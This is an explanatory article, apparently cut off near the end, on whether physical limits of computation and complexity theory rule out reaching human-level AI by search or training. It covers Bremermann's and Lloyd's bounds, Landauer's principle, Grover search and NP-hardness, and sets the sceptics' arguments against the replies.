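# Can Human-Level Intelligence Be Reached by Search or Training Within the Physical Limits of Computation?

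## The question and the two positions

Some computational problems have so many candidate answers that no computer could check them all. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science disagree about whether producing a machine as intelligent as a person is a problem of this kind. Both sides accept, at least for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a physical process that some computer program could in principle match. But the sceptics hold that every method of producing human-level intelligence would need more time, matter and energy than any physical computer could have.

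The worry is older than most of the theory behind it. In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, calculated that a computer the size of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10^93 bits. *Transcomputational Problems*, an essay on his work, quotes his conclusion that problems with vast numbers of possibilities "will not be solved by sheer data processing quantity". Sceptics about AI can cite his estimate, but Bremermann did not think such problems were hopeless. Optimists can cite his advice that researchers look for refinements and tricks suited to specific problems.

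Others argue, on separate grounds, that no program could match human thinking even in principle. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), for instance, argues that mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that a general intelligence is. If that were right, more computation would not help. The dispute about how much computation it would take to find such a program arises only among people who grant that the program could exist.

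### The sceptical argument and the reply

People tend to make the sceptical case in pieces. Put together, it runs:

1. Producing intelligence, or exercising it, requires solving intractable problems, meaning problems for which every method that always works becomes hopelessly slow as the problem grows.
2. The exact and fully general methods for such problems take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.
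3. The physical world allows only a limited number of steps.
4. Therefore neither search nor training can reach human-level intelligence.

The most developed academic version comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They describe building human-like AI as a search for one object in a space of possibilities, and claim to prove mathematically that no feasible procedure can carry out this search by learning from data on human behaviour. Iris van Rooij repeated the claim in 2026, in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, saying that even if companies keep spending astronomical resources on training, their systems will not get close to human cognition.

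A more speculative version appears in a forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*. The post treats designing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle problems in any domain, as a search for a program that scores highly on a hypothetical scale rating every program's intelligence. It conjectures that the computation needed to find the best program grows exponentially with the program's length. The post draws suggestive parallels with known hard problems but offers no proof.

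The reply has premises of its own:

1. Intelligence requires good-enough answers to the problems that actually arise. It does not require exact answers to every problem of a given type.
2. Good-enough answers to those problems are often cheap, even where exact and general ones are not.
3. Natural selection, a process with limited resources and no foresight, produced brains that give such answers.
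4. Therefore a limited process can find an intelligent system, and an engineered process may be able to do so as well.

Defenders of the reply can accept most of the sceptical argument, including that exact general methods are exponentially slow and that the supply of steps is finite. They reject its opening premise, that intelligence involves solving such problems exactly and in general. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against the sceptical view, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He writes that a machine that outdid people would need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution, not the ability to solve arbitrary hard problems quickly. A heuristic is a method that often gives a good answer but does not guarantee one.

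*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* describes natural selection as slow and inefficient, even compared with human thinking, and holds that the remarkable thing is that it works at all. This inefficiency supports the reply, because if such a crude process could produce a brain, the task cannot require a perfect method, unless the process was extraordinarily lucky.

### Trying everything

A hypothetical lock has 20 switches, each either up or down, and opens at only one setting. Each added switch doubles the number of settings, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576. Computer scientists call the set of all candidates, here the settings, the search space. Exhaustive search, or brute force, means trying candidates until one passes the test, with no information about where to look. A thief who tries one setting a second will open this lock within about 12 days.

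A lock with 400 switches has twenty times as many parts as the earlier one and about 2.6 × 10^120 settings. If Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could rule out one setting with every bit it processed, it would cover about one setting in every 3 × 10^27 by the end of its run. Even 309 switches would be slightly too many for it.

The lock shows the difference between polynomial and exponential growth. The number of steps needed to solve a problem of size n grows polynomially if it rises as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponentially if it rises with n as the exponent, as in 2^n.

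| Size (n) | n² | n³ | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | about 1 million |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 10^15 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | about 10^30 |
| 400 | 160,000 | 64 million | about 10^120 |

A computer that runs a billion steps a second finishes 64 million steps in less than a tenth of a second, but it would take about 40 trillion years to finish the 2^100 steps in the last column. A machine a thousand times faster could solve problems ten times as large using a method that takes n³ steps. If the method takes 2^n steps, the faster machine could only handle a lock with ten more switches.

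Growth rates describe how the required computation increases as problems get larger without limit, so applying them to intelligence requires caution. A problem whose computation grows exponentially can still be feasible at the size that matters. A commenter made this objection under *Computation complexity of AGI design*, and the author conceded that designing ever better AGI could be exponentially hard while the human level remained within reach of practical resources.

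A problem with a huge search space can still be easy. *Transcomputational Problems* repeats a story that Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, likes to tell about his first program. He wanted to find a knight's tour, a route that takes a chess knight to every square of the board exactly once, so he wrote code to try every possible move at each step. Before running it, he worked out that it would need about 10^25 years. Yet people solve this puzzle by hand. A rule of thumb from 1823, always moving to the square with the fewest onward moves, usually produces a tour on the first attempt.

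Such shortcuts don't work on the lock because a failed attempt gives the thief no information. A setting with 399 switches right fails in the same way as a setting with none right. Suppose the lock were badly made, and clicked a little louder for each correct switch. The thief could then flip the switches one at a time, undo any flip that made the click quieter, and open the lock after trying each switch once, even though the search space would be as large as before. Another commenter under the forum post made the general point that brute force is the best available method only when every candidate is equally likely to be right and bad candidates give no information about where the good ones are. Real-world problems seldom meet these conditions.

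### Following a slope

Modern AI systems come from training, which works much more like the badly made lock. A neural network is a program that does simple arithmetic with a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Its input is numbers that encode, for example, an image or a sentence. The first layer of the network multiplies these by some of the parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple curved or kinked function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with other parameters. The last layer's results are the output. The same network might translate French with one set of parameter values and produce gibberish with another.

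To train the network, engineers need examples, a measure of error, and a way to lower the error, usually gradient descent. The smallest possible network has a single parameter w and multiplies its input by w. Suppose its one training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6, so w should be 3. If w starts at 1, the network outputs 2, which is off by 4, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error is −16, which means that a small increase in w lowers the squared error by about 16 times that increase. Gradient descent changes w by a fraction of the slope, in the direction that lowers the error. With a fraction of one tenth, w rises by 1.6 to 2.6, and the squared error drops to 0.64. A second step takes w to 2.92 and the squared error to about 0.03. Gradient descent approaches the correct value by following the slope, without listing and testing the possible values of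 w.

Real networks have millions or billions of parameters, so the slope becomes a list, called the gradient, with one entry for each parameter. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting from the error at the output and working backwards through the layers. A single pass gives every entry and takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once. Backpropagation only supplies the slopes and does not itself search for anything. Gradient descent uses them to change all the parameters together.

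Training visits far fewer settings than enumeration would. Even if each parameter in a billion-parameter network could have only two values, the number of possible settings would be about 300 million digits long. A training run of a million steps visits a million of them.

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real numbers as computers store them. Engineers measure a training run in total FLOP and a machine's speed in FLOP per second.

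An argument that rests only on the size of the search space therefore does not apply to training. But this is not enough to dismiss the sceptics, because following a slope can lead to a poor solution, and because van Rooij and colleagues do not assume that training is brute force. They say that their result holds for any learning method, including those not yet invented.

The main published answer is Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He objects that the proof concerns learning from arbitrary data, whereas data on human behaviour are highly structured. Every learning method also has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and a suitable bias might make the problem manageable even where a blind search would fail. For example, convolutional networks are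 particularly easy to train on natural images. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved it impossible to learn human-like AI from data, not that he has shown it to be possible.

### Finding, running and solving everything

The first premise of the sceptical argument mentions "producing" intelligence and "exercising" it together, and a good deal of confusion starts there. Three questions need separate answers:

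- Is it feasible to find an intelligent system?
- Is it feasible to run one, once it exists?
- Could such a system solve every hard problem?

No computer could find the combination of the lock's 400 switches by brute force, but a person who has the combination can set it in a few minutes. In the same way, an intelligent program might need little computation to run but an infeasible amount to discover.

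There is little dispute that human-level intelligence can run within the physical limits of computation, because human brains are subject to those limits and already exercise it. Anyone who holds that intelligent behaviour requires exact solutions to intractable problems has to explain how people manage to behave intelligently. The more careful sceptics do not make that claim. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that every candidate program in their proof runs in polynomial time, so that their conclusion does not depend on how much computation the program needs. *Computation complexity of AGI design* likewise assumes that the human brain contains no device for instantly solving intractable problems.

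Computers almost certainly cannot solve every hard problem, but this matters less than people often suppose. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, has argued that because some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, people who work on hard problems need never worry about running out of work. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that Myhrvold's own examples of AI success, chess and Go, are computationally hard in the same sense, yet machines beat people at both. A limit that applies to both machines and people gives people no advantage. The essay concludes that complexity theory shows at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent".

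Complexity also comes up in arguments about what would happen after machines reached the human level. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam has argued that an AI could not improve itself explosively. If the effort of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a system only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is 70 per cent of the AI's own level. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that the AI could do better by copying itself. Naam's argument is about how quickly machines might pull ahead of people, so even if it is right, human-level AI could still be easy to build.

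The remaining question is whether search or training can find human-level intelligence, and this is where the two sides really disagree. Defenders of the reply rely heavily on the fact that humans exist, which shows that the search has succeeded at least once. The forum post contains the obvious objection that in a large enough universe, even a wildly improbable success will happen somewhere, and only in such places will anyone exist to reflect on it. We would therefore find ourselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, however small the odds were. This is a fair objection to relying on our existence alone. To answer it, the defenders need evidence from the history of life about how natural selection produced intelligence and whether it needed that much luck.

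### What "human-level" means

How hard it is to reach human-level intelligence depends on how one defines it. van Rooij and colleagues describe human-level AI as "able to incorporate arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems". They mean the ordinary breadth of human thought, such as a person's ability to play chess, wonder why the opponent has left the room angrily, and later use the episode in a novel. Taken literally, however, a system that solved arbitrary new problems would surpass any human. Their proof uses a different standard, which looks much lower. A program passes if, somewhat more often than chance, it picks a behaviour that people might display in the same situation.

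Human-level intelligence, as the two positions use the term, is performance that matches that of people across the range of intellectual tasks. A machine that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else does not qualify. Human-level performance may still include mistakes, as people's does, and the machine need not work like a brain or reproduce what any particular person would say.

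## How much computation physics allows

The sceptical argument's third premise is that the physical world allows only a limited number of steps. This is its least controversial premise, and physicists have estimated the limit. We can compare their estimates with a search by working out how many switches a lock could have if every setting had to be tested within a given number of operations. If one operation is enough to test one setting, 2^n operations are enough for a lock with n switches.

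### Bremermann's limit

Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, derived his ceiling from mass-energy equivalence and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. He supposed that a computer represents information with energy levels. A machine of mass m has at most mc² of energy to use for this, where c is the speed of light. The uncertainty principle, as Bremermann read it, means that a measurement lasting a time Δt cannot distinguish energies closer together than h/Δt, where h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The most economical scheme divides the machine's energy into packets of that size and uses the presence or absence of each packet to represent one bit. This gives mc²Δt/h bits in time Δt, so the machine can process at most mc²/h bits per second. For one gram, the limit is about 1.4 × 10^47, which he rounded up to 2 × 10^47.

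The figure includes the mass of the power supply and counts every bit that passes along any channel inside the machine, so parallel processing cannot exceed it. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10^27 grams, and Bremermann took its age to be at most 10^10 years, or about 3 × 10^17 seconds. Multiplying the figure by this mass and age gives about 4 × 10^92 bits, which he rounded up to 10^93.

He compared this with the sizes of some searches he considered out of reach. Chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves, and a grid of 100 by 100 black or white cells has about 10^3000 possible patterns. Another of his examples, a choice among all combinations of 300 yes-or-no variables, is closer to feasible than he suggested. At one bit of processing for each of the roughly 2 × 10^90 combinations, the Earth-sized computer would finish in a small fraction of its run. But a machine has to read each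 combination to test it, and reading 300 bits each time would use most of the 10^93 bits.

Bremermann called his limit a conjecture, and its derivation is questionable. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd reports the criticism that the derivation misinterprets the uncertainty principle. The principle limits how quickly a physical system can change into a clearly different state, not how quickly someone can measure an energy.

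### The Margolus-Levitin theorem

Margolus and Levitin proved the modern version of the limit in 1998, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. They showed that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, takes at least a time h/4E to move from one quantum state to an orthogonal one. Two states are orthogonal if some measurement can tell them apart with certainty, as a computer needs to do with a 0 and a 1.

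The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of components with definite energies E_n and weights p_n, and the weights add up to 1. Each component rotates like the hand of a clock, at a speed proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at time t and the state at the start is

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−2πi E_n t/h)

and the two states are orthogonal when S is zero. For any x that is zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component and adding up gives a relation between the real and imaginary parts of S:

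Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, both of its parts are zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h. So t cannot be less than h/4E.

One joule therefore allows at most 4/h, or about 6 × 10^33, changes of state per second. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, gives this figure. Margolus and Levitin give half that rate, 3 × 10^33, for a long computation, because it has to keep moving to new states and only a system that alternates between two states can reach the higher rate. For the lock, this factor of two equals one switch. Physicists are still refining the theorem. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches the limit exactly, and *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* (2026) extends the theorem to the rate at which the average value of a measurable quantity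 can change.

Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, applied the theorem to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram. If all of its mass-energy, about 9 × 10^16 joules, went into computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. This is four times what Bremermann's formula gives before rounding, so his result was close to the accepted number even though his derivation was faulty. In a year the machine could try every setting of a lock with 193 switches. Dividing the work among many processors would not help, because each would get only a share of the energy and run proportionally slower. Real computers are far slower than this limit. Nearly all of their energy stays in the mass of their particles, and, as *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out, each logic gate in an electronic computer moves millions of electrons.

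*Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2002) applies the same calculation to everything within the cosmic horizon, the region from which light has had time to reach us. Matter has an average density ρ of about 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre. If the universe has age t, the region's volume is roughly (ct)³, so its energy is about ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by Planck's constant gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total since the Big Bang, about 10^120. The calculation ignores factors of two and π. Lloyd also estimated, deliberately on the high side, that all the world's computers had performed 10^31 operations in the previous two years.

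### The price of erasing a bit

Heat sets a separate limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit unavoidably releases heat. Erasure sets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the bit's final state no longer shows which it was. But the microscopic laws of physics never merge two states into one, so the difference must be preserved somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, as heat. The minimum heat released is kT ln 2 joules per bit, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

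A brute-force search on a conventional computer needs about one erasure for each candidate. Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, gets this figure from a machine that counts through the candidates in binary. Adding 1 to a binary number flips two bits on average, one of them from 1 back to 0.

Ember, an energy think tank, estimates that the world's electricity demand in 2025 was 31,779 terawatt-hours (Argus Media, *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise*, 2026). That is 1.14 × 10^20 joules, enough for 4 × 10^40 erasures at room temperature, or roughly 2^135. With a year of the world's electricity, a perfectly efficient machine could try nearly every setting of a lock with 135 switches. A lock with 155 switches would take about a million years' supply.

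Cooling the machine reduces the energy each erasure takes, but not by enough to matter. At 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of empty space, an erasure takes about 110 times less energy than at room temperature, which would let a search cover fewer than seven more switches. Riedinger considers a machine that runs this cold and uses all the energy the Sun will radiate in the next five billion years. Its chance of finding a 256-bit key, the kind of secret number that protects high-security messages, would be about 3 in 100 billion.

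Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the input can be worked out from the output. AND loses information because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that computers can work without operations like AND. A reversible computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. Correcting an error still means erasing a bit, but Riedinger notes that physics sets no minimum error rate.

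A reversible computer could therefore search through far more candidates than Landauer's principle seems to allow. But it would still need at least one step for each candidate. The Margolus-Levitin limit applies to steps whether or not they give off heat, so reversible computing doesn't raise the universe's limit of 10^120 operations.

### What the budgets buy

The table converts these budgets into switches, at one operation or one erasure per setting.

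| Budget | Operations or erasures | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| All the world's computers for two years, around 2001 (Lloyd's high estimate) | 10^31 | 103 |
| World electricity for a year, at room temperature | 4 × 10^40 | 135 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer for a year | 1.7 × 10^58 | 193 |
| The Sun's remaining output, at 2.7 kelvins | 3 × 10^66 | 221 |
| Bremermann's Earth-sized computer for the Earth's age | 10^93 | 309 |
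| The observable universe since the Big Bang | 10^120 | 399 |

The whole history of the universe allows more than 10^79 times as much computation as a year of electricity, which adds 264 switches. The last row is also generous, since it assumes that each test takes the least possible computation. If each test took a billion operations, the total in that row would fall by 30 switches.

For the same reason, it makes little difference which physicist's estimate is right. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) repeats Lloyd's figure of 10^120 for the universe, while *The Observer World* (2026) puts it at about 10^121, which would allow three more switches. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that, because of gravity, Lloyd's limit for the one-kilogram computer is too high by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial. Those corrections would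 remove 10 and 30 switches, respectively.

### Quantum search

*Transcomputational Problems* lists quantum computation among the things Bremermann left out. A quantum computer can hold all 2^n settings of a lock in superposition, but reading the result produces only one of them. It therefore cannot simply try them all at once and pick out the right one, as people often assume. Each setting has an amplitude, a number that can be positive or negative, and the probability of reading that setting is the square of its amplitude. At first every amplitude is 1/√(2^n), so reading the result at that point would be a random guess.

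Lov Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, raises the probability of the correct setting over many rounds. In each round, the computer first tests the superposition, which reverses the sign of the correct setting's amplitude and leaves the others alone. Then it replaces every amplitude with its mirror image about the average. This moves the correct setting's amplitude from well below the average to well above it, making it about 2/√(2^n) larger than before the round. After about (π/4) × √(2^n) rounds, the correct setting has nearly all the probability. For the lock with 20 switches, this takes 804 rounds, while a classical search would need about half a million tries on average.

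Grover's algorithm can search the 2^n settings of n switches in about 2^(n/2) steps, roughly doubling the number of switches it can search in a given number of steps. The universe's 10^120 operations would be enough for about 800 switches.

Christof Zalka proved in 1999 that no quantum algorithm can beat Grover's when a test reveals only whether a candidate is right. The rough reason is that each test has to spread its probability over all N candidates, so some candidate gets only about 1/N of the probability, and so an amplitude of about 1/√N. If that candidate is the right one, each test can change the computer's state by only about twice that amplitude. Unless the number of tests is comparable to √N, the computer will behave almost exactly as if the candidate were wrong.

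Quantum computers gain more than this if energy is the scarce resource. They work reversibly, so they don't have to use Landauer's minimum energy for each candidate. Riedinger finds that for a quantum search for an n-bit key, the energy supplied multiplied by the running time must be at least about (h/2π) × √(2^n). In principle, a 65-megawatt quantum data centre could find a 256-bit key in less than a tenth of a second. A conventional data centre with the same power would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a 128-bit key in five years. Riedinger concludes that keys need to be about three times as long, rather than twice as long, to give the same protection against a quantum attacker.

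Even so, exponential growth limits the length of key that a search is guaranteed to find. Riedinger imagines converting all the matter that could ever be useful to someone on Earth into energy for one quantum computer, and running it until stars stop forming, about 100 trillion years from now. That computer would not be guaranteed to find a key longer than 830 bits. The calculation treats the machine as compact, so it ignores the time signals would take to cross it.

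Zalka's proof, like the table, does not cover problems that give clues. One such problem is testing whether a number is prime, an example used in *Transcomputational Problems*. Testing a 300-digit number by trying every divisor up to its square root would take about 10^150 divisions, far more than the universe could have performed. With a better method, an ordinary computer can test the number in well under a second.

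### Whether energy limits speed

Lloyd's estimates assume that each operation takes the computer to a new orthogonal state, but *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows that it doesn't have to. Jordan's design includes a clock, a set of quantum bits that counts the computer's operations. The clock starts in a superposition of many readings, spread over a range about as long as the computation. As this superposition moves forward, the computer performs its operations in the right order, but its state at each moment overlaps heavily with its state just before. However long the computation, it passes through only about three mutually orthogonal states. The Margolus-Levitin theorem still holds, but it doesn't limit the number of operations in this design.

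Jordan doubts that this makes unlimited speed possible. For the speed to grow without limit at a fixed energy, the forces between the computer's parts would have to get stronger as the computation got longer. He leaves open whether another design could avoid this. Brute force would also need a very large clock. The basic design uses one quantum bit per operation for its clock, so trying 2^400 settings would take at least 2^400 quantum bits. A more compact clock would need about 2^200, still billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth, and six quantum bits would have to interact at once. Shrinking the clock further would require even more of them to interact at once, which Jordan considers unrealistic in the extreme case.

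He suggests that the speed of light may limit computation even where energy does not. Two neighbouring parts of a computer cannot complete a joint operation before a signal has passed between them. If the parts are atoms about 10^-10 metres apart, that takes at least 3 × 10^-19 seconds. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had performed one operation in every such interval since the Big Bang, the total would be about 10^116 operations, enough to try every setting of a lock with 386 switches.

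## What it means for a problem to be intractable

The sceptical argument starts from the premise that producing or exercising intelligence requires solving intractable problems. In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions of the same form, called instances, such as "Is this number prime?" asked of every whole number. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the instance's size. A problem can therefore be intractable even if nearly all of its instances are easy.

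### P, NP and satisfiability

The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether any assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Here is a small one:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B) and (not B or C) and (not B or not C)

Each bracket is a clause, and a satisfying assignment has to make at least one item in every clause true. Three variables have only eight possible assignments, but reasoning is quicker than trying them all. If B were true, the third clause would require C to be true and the fourth would require it to be false, so B must be false. The second clause then requires A to be false, and the first requires C to be true. This is the only satisfying assignment, and adding the clause (A or not C) would rule it out, leaving the formula with no solution.

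An algorithm can inspect the clauses of a SAT formula for clues about which assignments might satisfy it. No one knows whether any algorithm can always use those clues to avoid an exponential search.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because anyone with a satisfying assignment can put in the values and check each clause. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether the reverse is true, but most experts believe that P is not equal to NP, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

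Computer scientists compare problems using reductions. A reduction translates each instance of one problem, in polynomial time, into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, a manager might have to pick one person from each of several groups when certain pairs of people refuse to work together. A SAT formula can be translated into this problem by making each clause a group with one person for each item. Two people refuse to work together if one stands for a variable and the other for its negation. The formula above gives the groups {A, B, C}, {not A, B}, {not B, C} and {not B, not C}. The manager can pick C, not A, not B and not B, which is the satisfying assignment again. A fast method for picking teams would therefore give a fast method for SAT.

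In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to SAT, and Leonid Levin proved a similar result independently. The formula in Cook's proof has variables for the contents of a computer's memory at each step of checking an answer, and clauses that force each step to follow from the previous one. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some answer would pass the check. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. SAT is NP-hard, and so is picking teams, because any NP problem can be translated into SAT, and SAT into picking teams. A translation in the other direction, from picking teams into SAT, would show only that picking teams is no harder than SAT.

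### What an NP-hardness proof leaves open

If P is not equal to NP, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. An algorithm may still be fast on the instances people care about.

SAT instances in which no clause has more than two items form a problem called 2-SAT, which is in P. The clause (A or B) means that if A is false, B must be true, and if B is false, A must be true. An algorithm can draw an arrow for each implication. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, one chain of arrows leads from the variable to its negation and another leads back. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible assignments, but a computer can follow the arrows in a fraction of a second. If clauses can have three items, the problem is NP-hard again.

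Practical instances are often easy even without such a rule. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to check circuit designs and software. A typical solver picks a value for one variable, follows the consequences, and goes back if it reaches a contradiction. It then works out which choices caused the contradiction and adds a clause that forbids that combination, which can rule out a huge number of assignments at once. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, who translated planning problems into SAT. One formula, from a test problem about satellites, had 19.89 million variables and about 70 million clauses. The number of possible assignments is about six million digits long, yet his planner found a plan in 14.5 seconds without undoing any choice. For another formula, with 1.12 million variables, it proved that no satisfying assignment exists.

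Exponential growth also matters less at moderate sizes if it is slow. One randomised algorithm for SAT with three literals per clause has a proven running time that grows roughly as 1.31^n. With 100 variables, that is about 5 × 10^11 steps, which take nine minutes at a billion steps a second. At the same speed, 2^100 steps would take trillions of years. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial but useless, since it needs about 10^30 steps even when n is 2. Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so two programs in the same class can differ a thousandfold in speed.

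### When typical instances are hard

Random formulas can be hard too. Suppose each clause contains three variables picked at random, each negated with probability 1/2. Every clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n × (7/8)^m satisfying assignments on average. This average falls below 1 at about 5.2 clauses per variable, and well beyond that point almost no formula is satisfiable. In experiments, formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable earlier, at about 4.27 clauses per variable, because a few formulas with very many solutions pull up the average.

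Solvers finish quickly when a formula has far fewer clauses than this, because solutions are plentiful, and when it has far more, because contradictions appear after a few choices. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found that running times peak close to the change. A formula there with several hundred variables can be too hard for a solver that has to prove that no solution exists, though specialised methods have found solutions to formulas with a million variables at slightly lower ratios. So a random formula can be much harder than a planning problem with tens of thousands of times as many variables.

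Cryptographers need hardness on average, because a code is worthless if most of its keys are easy to find. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Adi Shamir broke the basic version four years later. The scheme's lists had a hidden regularity that made them easy to solve, although subset sum is still hard in general. Many codes now rely on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large random primes. Factoring is probably not NP-hard, but nobody knows how to do it quickly on an ordinary computer. Nobody has shown that secure codes must exist if P is not equal to NP, either.

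The sceptics need something like the kind of hardness cryptographers rely on. They have to show that the problem is hard in the instances an intelligent being meets, or in the one its designers face, and an NP-hardness proof alone cannot show this.

### From hard problems to weak AI

Ramez Naam argues against rapid self-improvement on the grounds that real-world problems get disproportionately harder as they grow. His main example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did in the 1950s, but modelling molecules is still hard, and even the fastest and least accurate methods take time that grows with the square of the problem's size. He thinks designing minds is likely to be similar. One of his readers, Paul Baumbart, modelled an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself with a fixed amount of computing power. When he assumed almost any disproportionate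 growth in difficulty, each redesign improved the AI less than the last, and its intelligence levelled off.

Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the steps needed to get from such facts to the conclusion that AI will have little effect on the world.

| Step | Branwen's objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent must solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult. | The proofs concern exact, general solutions in the worst case, which agents seldom need. |
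| 2. An agent can solve such tasks only at small sizes. | He gives no separate objection, but the large SAT formulas are counterexamples. |
| 3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger tasks than the others. | Better hardware, better code and more resources can make a large difference. |
| 4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards. | In a competition, a tiny advantage can decide who wins. |
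| 5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences. | Advantages compound. |
| 6. So even an AI that becomes the best agent has small long-term consequences. | This depends on all the earlier steps. |
| 7. If each AI has small consequences, so do all AIs together. | People could run millions or billions of copies. |
| 8. So AI will have small long-term consequences. | This fails if any step above fails. |

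Branwen supports his objection to the fifth step by comparing Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating with that of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94 per cent of games, and so about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. His objection to the third step is less convincing, because extra speed gains very little if a task takes 2^n operations. The first two steps concern whether tasks do grow like that.

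Only those two steps bear on whether machines can match people. Branwen responds to the first by listing ways around a hardness result. A program can use randomness and accept a small chance of error, return an answer close to the best, or specialise in one kind of data. People can also change the problem, for example by painting white lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that navigates badly to follow.

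Naam counts protein folding as exponentially difficult in some important cases. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models, yet many proteins fold within seconds, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 can predict the shapes of many of them. Natural selection favours proteins that fold reliably, so those found in cells are not a sample of the worst cases.

Aaronson adds that if P does not equal NP, that would limit "all classical digital computation", and plausibly human brains as well, so it gives people no advantage over machines. A proof that P equals NP would not guarantee that machines overtake people.

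Dean and Naibo (2024) take a similar view of mathematics in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, although they argue for a limit on AI. They hold that settling open questions will remain difficult for computers for essentially the same reason it is difficult for people. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof from the usual axioms. But this, too, is a result about all statements, and mathematicians work on a tiny selection of them.

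One of Dean and Naibo's examples shows how far a search can get. In 2016 a SAT solver proved that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is given one of two colours, some Pythagorean triple (whole numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c²) will be all one colour. They describe this as brute force, by which they mean a refined form of generating and testing candidates. The solver cannot have tried all 2^7825 colourings, since the universe has had time for only about 2^399 operations.

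The other half of the sceptics' premise concerns producing intelligence. Complexity classes describe how the computation a problem requires grows across infinitely many instances, but building one human-level system is a single task, and a growth rate doesn't determine how hard a single task is. Van Rooij and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining a family of learning problems. Training a neural network is also NP-hard in the worst case, but that result doesn't establish how hard it is on the data engineers use.

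### Fixed computation per token

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) applies complexity theory to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, combining information from all the tokens so far to choose the next.

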